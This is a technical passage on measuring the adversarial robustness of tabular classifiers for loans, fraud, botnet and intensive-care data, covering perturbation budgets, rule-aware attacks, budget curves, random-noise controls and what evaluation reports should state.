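The final check on CAPGD measures the distance over the whole row, so a recalculated instalment uses up budget along with the loan amount. If the budget represents the attacker's expense, the instalment shouldn't count, because the lender's software recalculates it at no expense to the applicant. If the budget represents what a reviewer might notice, there is some case for counting the instalment, but a lower instalment that matches a smaller loan is hardly more suspicious than the smaller loan alone.

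Counting the instalment also reduces how much the attacker can change the loan. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the applicant could cut the loan request by $4,500 if only the loan counted, but by about $2,900 if the instalment counted too. Under L-infinity, counting both would lower the limit to about $3,800. Each further column that the lender derives from the loan can tighten an L2 budget more, even though the applicant fills in the same form. A lender could therefore make its model appear more robust at a fixed ε just by adding derived columns.

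Setting the budget on the fields the attacker controls avoids this. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) did so for credit card fraud in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Their models use "profiles", such as the number of transactions on a card in the last 24 hours. To raise this count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move other transactions into the same 24 hours, which would also change other profiles. Their attack changes the details of one transaction instead, and the software then updates the profiles. If spending on a card in the last hour totals $1,200, including the current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150.

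The budget is a sum of costs in points, based partly on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change to the transaction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely new card | 49 |

Switching to a new card number resets all the profiles of the old card, so the count of recent transactions returns to 1. The switch uses 33 points of the budget, however many columns it changes. A distance measured on the model's inputs would grow with every profile that changed, and might rule out switching cards, which is one of the most common things fraudsters do.

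Measuring the perturbation on the original fields also lets the program check the budget before it updates the features derived from them. Those updates can be inexact. Melo and colleagues recalculate totals exactly but estimate many time-based profiles, using hourly averages for large groups of transactions and a regression model for small ones. The model under attack might misclassify a row with estimated profiles but classify it correctly with the real ones. The researchers report that training on these attacks lowered performance on unaltered data by 4% to 7% but prevented larger drops under attack, which ranged from about 30% to performance no better than guessing.

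They attacked a tree-based model by search. A gradient attack can use the same kind of budget if the derived columns come from smooth formulas. The tester places the formulas in front of the model, so that the attack changes the loan amount and the program calculates the instalment from it before every prediction. The gradient then includes both the direct effect of a larger loan and its effect through the instalment.

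Leaving out the second effect can make the attack change a feature in the wrong direction. Suppose a model's default score falls by 0.3 for each standard deviation of loan amount and rises by 0.8 for each standard deviation of instalment. An attack that used only the loan column to lower the score would increase the loan amount. But each standard deviation of loan amount adds about 1.2 standard deviations of instalment, so the score would rise by about 0.66 once the software updated the row.

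Sometimes no exact formula links a dependent column to the others. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, train regression models to predict dependent columns from the others and use the predictions to correct the row during the attack. Their simplest example of a dependent column is body mass index, which follows from height and weight. Errors in the regression model can use up budget. If it predicts 29.5 for a patient whose recorded value is 30.2, replacing the value moves the row before the attack has changed anything. Adding only the change in the prediction to the recorded value would avoid this.

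### One budget and four ways to apply the rules

FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, shows how much these choices matter when ε stays fixed. In each of three runs per dataset, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers and attacked that same network in up to four ways. Every attack used ten steps of CAPGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on standardised columns:

- **No rules:** the attack ignores the table's rules.
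- **Filtering:** the attack is the same, but a checker discards invalid rows afterwards.
- **Rules built in:** the attack repairs the row after every step. On Lending Club it recalculates the instalment, and on the other tables it restores whole categories.
- **Rules and attacker limits:** the attack also leaves alone every column that a real attacker couldn't edit, such as credit-bureau records.

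The networks' scores are PR-AUC values, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model ranks the rare bad cases above the good ones. A valid success is an altered row that changes the model's prediction and obeys every rule. The counts are averages over the three runs.

| Data and score before attack | Method | Score under attack | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, 0.308 | No rules | 0.105 | 3.7 |
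| | Filtering | 0.306 | 3.7 |
| | Rules built in | 0.105 | 2,071.0 |
| | Rules and attacker limits | 0.105 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, 0.433 | No rules | 0.075 | 0.0 |
| | Filtering | 0.433 | 0.0 |
| | Rules built in | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| | Rules and attacker limits | 0.412 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments, 0.626 | No rules | 0.005 | 0.0 |
| | Filtering | 0.626 | 0.0 |
| | Rules built in | 0.440 | 17.0 |
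| | Rules and attacker limits | 0.501 | 13.0 |

On Lending Club, a tester who filtered the rows would find about four successes among roughly 26,800 test loans and might call the network robust. Building the rules and the attacker's limits into the attack raises the count of successes to 2,832.3 with the same network and the same ε. The score of 0.105 is worse than random ranking, which would score about 0.20 because a fifth of the loans default.

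Adding limits to the rules raised the number of valid rows with changed predictions from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though this restricted the attacker further. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions in both cases, but the share that came from valid rows rose from 73.2% with rules alone to 100% with both. The limits probably kept the attack away from columns where its changes broke rules that the instalment repair doesn't cover.

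On IEEE-CIS, the limits had the opposite effect and cut valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network there relies mostly on columns a fraudster can't edit, while the loan network relies on fields borrowers fill in themselves. A test that enforces the table's rules without accounting for who controls each column would therefore greatly overstate the danger on IEEE-CIS.

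The filtered scores need careful interpretation. On IEEE-CIS, no altered row passed the filter, yet the filtered score of 0.433 equals the score before the attack. The software apparently put the original rows back, in which case the score measures performance without an attack. A fourth dataset, of anonymised card payments, has no known rules to enforce, and filtering did not change its score.

The budget also appears to have ruled out every change of category, although the researchers don't mention this. An ε of 0.1 is far below the 0.5 needed to change a one-hot category under an L-infinity budget, so restoring whole categories returns every categorical field to its original value. If so, the 93.7 successes on IEEE-CIS came from numeric changes alone, and the results don't show what a fraudster could do by switching card type. The attacker limits for Lending Club let borrowers change a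 loan's purpose and term, but this makes no difference at this ε.

Some of the 2,832.3 successes may also lie slightly outside the budget, because the published algorithm repairs each row after projecting it onto the budget, and its final check covers only the prediction and the rules. On the invented lender's figures, a loan change of 0.1 standard deviations would move the instalment by 0.12, so the excess is probably small when the rate and term stay fixed. The code may include a distance check that the published algorithm omits. Reporting the largest change in each column of the finished rows would show whether any row exceeds the budget.

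Filtering can reverse the ranking of models. Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs only the model's output, so it works on tree-based models. On IEEE-CIS without rules, the neural network had the best score under attack, at 0.109, and XGBoost the worst, at 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost had the best, at 0.548, and the neural network the worst, at 0.432. The neural network's filtered score is almost the same as its score before any attack, so the second ranking may mostly reflect how well the models perform without an attack. They didn't run Square Attack with the rules built in, so these results don't show which model best withstands an attacker who obeys the rules.

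They did compare defences with both the rules and the attacker's limits in place. Training the neural network on rows attacked with the same ε of 0.1 raised its score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments. Clipping extreme inputs left the Lending Club score at 0.105 and lowered the scores on IEEE-CIS to 0.367 and on the simulated payments to 0.326.

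## Testing several budgets and reading the results

A test at one ε measures how many rows withstand that budget, but not how many withstand a slightly smaller or larger one. Suppose the invented lender tries two models on five applicants whom both correctly refuse. The table gives the smallest L-infinity budget, in standard deviations, that gets each applicant approved.

| Model | Smallest successful ε for each applicant | Robust accuracy at 0.15 | Robust accuracy at 0.35 |
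|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30 | 100% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.15, which allows $9,000 of extra income, model B looks much stronger. At 0.35, which allows $21,000, model B approves all five applicants, while model A still refuses three. A lender who tested only one of these budgets would miss the reversal.

A budget curve plots robust accuracy against ε. The tester runs the attack at a series of budgets, keeping the model, test rows, scaler, norm and rules the same. The series should start at ε = 0, where robust accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy on those rows. Yadav and colleagues run such a series on images, with up to 12 L-infinity budgets from 0 to 55/255. For tabular data, the most useful budgets lie just below and just above the points where new changes become possible. Closing one account takes 0.18 standard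 deviations, so tests at 0.17 and 0.19 would show how much robust accuracy falls when that change becomes possible.

The step size should grow with the budget. Yadav and colleagues take 100 steps of ε/10, so the attack can move up to 10ε in total, which leaves it enough steps to change direction. With a small fixed step, an attack that works at a small ε may never reach the boundary of the region allowed by a large ε.

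Finding each row's smallest successful ε, as in the table above, gives the whole curve at once. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of rows whose smallest successful ε exceeds that budget.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack sweep

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues ran their combined gradient and search attack at four L2 budgets, on four datasets and five neural networks. The networks are older than today's pretrained tabular models, so the results are dated, but they include most of the curve shapes a tester is likely to see. The table shows a selection of the results, each giving the percentage of phishing addresses, bad loans, botnet records or non-surviving patients that the network still classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

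| Data | Network | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 81.4 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 31.5 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | TabNet | 93.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Intensive care (WiDS) | RLN | 77.5 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| | VIME | 72.3 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| | TabNet | 79.7 | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
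| Botnet (CTU) | RLN | 97.8 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Lending Club (LCLD) | STG | 66.4 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

On the phishing data, STG looks fairly robust at a budget of 0.25 and very weak at 1. It loses 42 percentage points between 0.5 and 1, and the sweep tests no budget in between. If a yes/no field is stored as a single 0/1 column, an attack can change it only once the budget reaches 1, so part of the loss may happen suddenly at that point. Comparing results at 0.9 and 1 would show whether it does.

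The ranking of two models can change with the budget. On the phishing data, TabNet has lower accuracy under attack than TabTransformer at ε = 0.25 (21.9% against 31.5%) but higher accuracy at ε = 0.5. On the intensive-care data, RLN is more accurate than VIME at ε = 0.5 (60.9% against 50.3%) but less accurate at ε = 5 (2.2% against 8.4%). The second reversal is less certain. The attack worked poorly at ε = 5 on that dataset, as TabNet's rise from 1.9% to 5.2% shows, so VIME's 8.4% may include rows that a better attack would have fooled.

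**Flat curves.** On the botnet data, RLN's robust accuracy stays at 94.0% while ε grows tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. That looks like robustness until the search half of the attack gets more time. These are the results at ε = 0.5:

| Botnet network | 50 search iterations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
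| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

With ten times as many search iterations, RLN fell from 94.0% to zero, so the original budget already contained rows that fooled it. Extra iterations of the gradient half of the attack made no difference on this dataset. Increasing ε had little effect partly because the search is designed to keep the change small whatever the budget. A larger ε helps only if the search has already found a row that fools the model but lies outside the smaller budget.

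STG and TabTransformer may be robust on the botnet data, or breaking them may require a different attack. Simonetto and colleagues raised ε and the number of iterations separately, so the results don't show what 1,000 iterations would do at ε = 5. TabTransformer had already fallen to 86.5% at ε = 5 with 100 iterations.

Running the attack for more iterations also lowered results that had seemed settled. STG's result on the phishing data at ε = 0.5 fell from 58.0% to 43.7% with 1,000 iterations. A tester can check for this by doubling the iterations until the curve stops changing.

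A curve can also be flat because the model assigns every row to the same class. Djilani and colleagues report that TabNet did this after adversarial training on home-equity credit data, so its accuracy on that class was 100% both before and during the attack. When researchers attack only one class, they should also give the model's accuracy on the other.

### Why robust accuracy can't rise with ε

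Write B(ε) for the set of valid rows within ε of the original row x. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, then every change that satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₁ also satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₂, so

B(ε₁) ⊆ B(ε₂)

where the symbol ⊆ means that the first set lies inside the second. If some row in B(ε₁) fools the model, that same row is in B(ε₂) and still fools it. True robust accuracy is the share of rows for which no row in B(ε) fools the model. As ε grows, it can therefore fall or stay level but never rise.

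The proof assumes that only ε changes. It doesn't apply if researchers train a new model or fit a new scaler for each budget. It also doesn't directly cover scores that depend on how rows rank against each other, such as the PR-AUC values in FraudBench.

A real attack finds only some of the altered rows that would fool a model, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. If measured robust accuracy rises with ε, the attack at the larger budget has missed changes that it found at the smaller one. On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy rises from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5. The true figure at ε = 5 is at most 38.5%, and the attack there missed changes it had found at ε = 1 for at least a tenth of the attacked loans. The results varied by less than one point between runs, so chance doesn't explain the rise. Robust accuracy also rose for TabTransformer and for VIME,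 which went from 0.3% to 2.2%.

Simonetto and colleagues don't explain these rises, but a likely cause is the step size in the gradient half of the attack. It starts at twice the budget, which is 10 units at ε = 5 if the attack scales each gradient to length 1. Even if the attack halves the step at every opportunity, the step is still at least 2.5 units for over half of the ten rounds, which is too large for columns scaled to between 0 and 1.

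*SORA* (2026), a paper on training image classifiers, contains a more extreme case. It tests a network trained on single-step FGSM attacks against both FGSM and PGD:

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% |

Under FGSM, the network seems far more robust at a budget of 5/255 than at 3/255, but PGD succeeds almost every time at both budgets. Even without the PGD results, the apparent gain in robustness is enough to show that FGSM failed.

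### Keeping earlier successes

Running the attack from the smallest budget upwards and storing every altered row that fools the model keeps measured accuracy from rising as the budget grows. Each stored row counts as a success at all larger budgets, so the attack can skip the original row at those budgets, which saves time.

Tracking which rows have been fooled is better than carrying forward the lowest robust accuracy. Suppose an attack on 100 rows fools rows 1 to 40 at ε = 1 and rows 31 to 60 at ε = 5, for measured robust accuracies of 60% and 70%. Carrying the lower figure forward gives 60% at ε = 5, but the two runs together fooled 60 different rows, so robust accuracy at ε = 5 is at most 40%.

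This repair doesn't make up for a weak attack. In the image example, it would lower the FGSM result at 5/255 from 91.33% to at most 38.17%, still far above PGD's 0.04%. A curve that falls smoothly can therefore still overstate robustness.

Successes from other attacks and other models also count if they meet the same budget and rules. At ε = 0.5, Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack succeeded on 477 rows where two search attacks both failed, and their own search attack succeeded on 953 rows where the other two attacks failed.

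Rows altered to fool one model can also fool another. When Djilani and colleagues attacked a random forest directly with the search attack on the loan data, the forest still caught 27.5% of the bad loans. It caught only 6.5% when they gave it rows altered to fool VIME. Testing with the direct attack alone would have overestimated the forest's robustness by at least 21 percentage points.

### When ε no longer limits anything

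When columns are scaled to between 0 and 1, no value can change by more than 1, so two rows with d numeric columns are at most √d apart in L2. For 28 columns, the limit is √28, or about 5.3, so an ε of 5.3 allows every possible row.

Freezing columns reduces the largest possible L2 distance between an original row and its altered version. The Lending Club data have 28 features, and Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 as unchangeable. If the distance uses columns scaled to between 0 and 1, as seems most likely, the maximum would be √9, or 3, if the nine remaining features were all numeric, and √18, or about 4.2, if they were all one-hot categories. An ε of 5 would then exclude nothing on this dataset, and the result at that budget would measure only whether some valid combination of the nine features fools the model. The same ε still restricts the attack on the botnet data, which have 432 changeable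 features.

A budget can be too large to be meaningful even when it is well below the maximum. In min-max units, two randomly chosen applicants of the invented lender are typically about 0.34 apart across the three numeric columns. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attack could give most applicants exactly the same income, loan amount and number of accounts as most other applicants. The lender might then be right to change its decision.

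Without running an attack, a tester can check whether a budget ε is too large. For each row to be attacked, the tester looks for a recorded row within ε that has the same values in the frozen columns and that the model assigns to the other class. Any such row is already a successful attack. If many rows have one, the budget is too large for the test to reveal much about the model, and an attack that fails on those rows has a faulty search.

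### Larger budgets and weaker attacks in TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench, the 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, tested a wider range of budgets than the 2024 sweep. It ran five attacks on 11 datasets, three with categorical features and eight with only numerical ones. The target models were logistic regression, a simple neural network, and two transformer networks, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, used the L-infinity norm, while DeepFool and C&W used L2. Gaussian noise served as a comparison. The stated budgets are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

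BIM became less successful against FT-Transformer at large budgets on five datasets. Its success rate fell from about 35% to nearly zero at the largest ε on the breast cancer data, and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE, a table of particle-physics measurements.

He and colleagues offer two explanations. BIM's steps may have been so large that they overshot the rows that would fool the model, or the model's decision boundary may be so complicated that a row crosses into the wrong class and then back into the right one. In both cases, the search failed to find misclassified rows that were within reach. A complicated boundary can explain the attack's path, but it can't make a model more robust at a larger ε, because those rows are still within reach.

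At ε = 1, a perfect attack would succeed on essentially every row. Every numeric column can move across its whole range, every category can change, and the benchmark imposes no rules or frozen columns, so any row can become any other, apart from values outside the training range. FT-Transformer also clearly assigns rows to both classes, since it classified 97.4% of the breast cancer test rows correctly. Yet BIM did almost no damage at this budget.

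A follow-up experiment supports the first explanation. He et al. cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 20, and the success rate stayed high at large budgets on all five datasets. They changed both settings together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered more. The paper also gives two values for the original step size, ε/10 in the setup description and 0.2 in the discussion. With ten steps of ε/10, an attack can reach the edge of its budget only if it never changes direction.

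Keeping the successes from smaller budgets would have removed the drops without any tuning. But BIM would have stayed at about 35% on the breast cancer data, so the smaller steps were still useful.

### Comparing L2 and L-infinity attacks

He et al. conclude that L-infinity attacks are more effective and L2 attacks less noticeable. On the two wine-quality datasets, for example, the L-infinity attacks reached high success rates at a much lower ε than DeepFool did.

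Some of that advantage comes from geometry. A perturbation's L-infinity norm, which is its largest absolute entry, is never greater than its L2 norm, so an L-infinity budget allows every change that an L2 budget with the same ε allows. If the benchmark measures each attack's ε in that attack's own norm, the L-infinity attacks have at least as many rows to choose from.

How the attacks' distances compare also depends on the budgets. On the income data (Adult), the average L2 distance was between 0 and 0.13 for C&W and between 0.30 and 0.41 for DeepFool, depending on the model. For the L-infinity attacks, it was mostly between 0.64 and 1.96, but PGD reached 4.42 against the simple neural network. He et al. attribute PGD's large distances to how it searches.

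A larger budget (ε) for PGD is a more likely cause. The paper gives 0.3 as the standard budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD in this comparison. At that budget, no change to the 30 columns of the breast cancer data can exceed 1.64 in L2, yet PGD's changes against FT-Transformer averaged 2.11. An appendix lists the budgets at which each attack's success levelled off. For FT-Transformer, these were 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM. If the comparison used these budgets, PGD had ten times BIM's budget, which would explain why it moved rows six times as far.

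Very small distances also need checking, because an attack that does nothing gets a perfect score for being unnoticeable. Against logistic regression on phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, C&W changed no features, so its average distance was zero. Averaging distances only over rows where the attack succeeded, and reporting the success rate alongside them, avoids this problem.

### Random noise at the same budget

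A high success rate may mean that the attack found a weakness, or that almost any change of that size makes the model misclassify rows. In TabAttackBench, Gaussian noise alone reached a success rate of 65.9% in its best case. That figure includes some rows the model already got wrong, because the benchmark's formula counts them as successes. For logistic regression on Higgs, another particle-physics table, the success rate is already 36% at ε = 0.

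In November 2026, Nassiri and colleagues reported a more careful comparison. They attacked only correctly classified rows. At each L-infinity budget ε, they also tried random noise, drawing each column's change uniformly between −ε and ε, and subtracted the noise's success rate from the attack's. They tested XGBoost and two pretrained models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which read labelled example rows together with the row to classify. The data were two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT.

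On CIC-IDS2017, the attack fooled TabICL 35.1 percentage points more often than random noise did at ε = 0.05, but only 0.6 points more often at ε = 0.5. The result at 0.5 is therefore evidence of general fragility rather than of a well-aimed attack. For the other two models, the gap was largest at middle budgets, reaching 38.0 points for TabPFN-2.5 at ε = 0.2 and 38.5 points for XGBoost at ε = 0.3.

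TabICL showed the opposite trend on N-BaIoT, where its gap grew from 0.001 at ε = 0.05 to 0.514 at ε = 0.5. A test at one budget would not show either trend.

A gap near zero between the success rates of the attack and of noise can mean that both succeed or that both fail, so results should include the two rates as well as the gap. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at ε = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of rows and noise on 26.1%.

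Nassiri and colleagues also sent each unchanged row to the target model twice and always got the same prediction, so randomness in the model didn't cause any of the attack's successes. They then compared the target with the substitute network they used to build the attack, and their predictions matched on about 98% to 99% of unchanged rows.

Their noise has the same limit as the attack but is usually smaller. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε changes a column by ε/2 on average, while an attack often uses the full ε. Choosing +ε or −ε at random for each column would be a stricter control. On the invented lender's model at ε = 0.6, ignoring the columns' allowed ranges and the need for a whole number of accounts, uniform noise gets the applicant approved in about 8% of draws and random signs do so in 25%, while the attack always succeeds. At ε = 2, uniform noise succeeds in 34% of draws.

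The success rate also depends on the number of draws. If each draw has an 8% chance of succeeding, at least one of 50 will succeed about 98% of the time. A single draw measures how fragile the model is to accidental errors. A method that makes 50 attempts is more fairly compared with 50 draws, which amount to a crude attack.

A different kind of noise can't serve as this control. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests models against FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.1 and against "salt and pepper" noise, which replaces some values with a minimum or maximum. This can move a column across most of its range, much further than the PGD budget is likely to allow. The noise test is useful for judging damage from corrupted data, but the difference between the two results doesn't measure how effective PGD's direction is.

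### Newer results for pretrained models

Djilani and colleagues repeated part of the 2024 sweep on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with attack budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On the loan and phishing data, robust accuracy fell a little between 0.25 and 0.5 and then levelled off, but it kept falling on the intensive-care data.

The phishing curve is flat for much the same reason as RLN's botnet curve. Search time limited the attack more than ε did. Raising the number of search iterations from 50 to 200 more than halved robust accuracy for both models. On the loan data, the extra iterations made no meaningful difference.

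The main results at ε = 0.5 show how much depends on the attack. The gradient attack doesn't apply to XGBoost.

| Data | Model | No attack | Gradient attack only | Gradient and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| | TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| | XGBoost | 67.9% | | 10.3% |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| | TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
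| | XGBoost | 97.4% | | 16.3% |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| | TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| | XGBoost | 80.4% | | 35.7% |

On the phishing data, the gradient attack alone makes TabICL look much more robust than TabPFNv2. Adding the search at the same budget reverses the ranking and lowers TabICL's robust accuracy by 63 percentage points.

A defence can widen this gap. Djilani and colleagues replaced some of a model's example rows with attacked ones, leaving its weights unchanged. When they made those rows with the gradient attack, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on the phishing data rose from 47.6% to 94.7% against the gradient attack, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% against the combined attack. Making the rows with the combined attack instead raised robust accuracy against that attack to 69.4%. All tests of the defended models used ε = 0.5, so they don't show how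 well the defence works at ε = 0.3, the budget used to build it.

Published curves have so few points partly because attacks take a lot of computing time. The two extra budgets in this sweep took about 60 hours on graphics processors, and the search accounts for more than 90% of an attack's computing time. Skipping the rows where the attack already succeeded at a smaller budget would reduce that time, most of all for weak models.

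### What to report

Many recent results still come from a single budget. The credit-scoring paper reports its full PGD settings (40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.1) but includes no curve of results across budgets. Zeng and colleagues also use only ε = 0.1 for their main results.

The report should also include results from repeated runs, because random variation can be larger than the effect of the attack. On one of Zeng and colleagues' datasets, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.598 under attack, but it varied between runs by 0.189 before the attack and 0.262 during it. Silva and colleagues list distance and running time beside each success rate, which helps readers judge whether a low rate comes from a robust model or a short search.

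The table lists what readers need to interpret or repeat a test, with an example for the invented lender. The report should also state which rows the attack targeted and the model's accuracy on each class before the attack.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaler | The method, the rows used to fit it and the resulting values | Standard deviations of the training rows: $60,000 of income, $9,000 of loan, 5.5 accounts |
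| Norm | The norm, and whether it applies to the finished row | L-infinity on the finished row's numeric columns |
| Encoding | How categories enter the distance, or their separate limit | One-hot for the model; at most one false category, counted separately |
| Weights | The weight or price of each column | 1 for every numeric column |
| ε in real units | The largest change in each column | At 0.1: $6,000 of income, $900 of loan, no accounts |
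| Changeable columns | Which fields the attacker controls, and why | All except phone verification, which the lender checks |
| Iterations | Steps, step size, restarts and search time | 100 steps of ε/10 from five starting points, repeated with 200 steps |
| Curve | Every budget tested, including zero, and how earlier successes count | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.17, 0.19, 0.3 and 0.5, with successes kept |
| Noise control | The type of noise, the number of draws and its success rate | Random +ε or −ε in each numeric column, one draw per row, at every budget |
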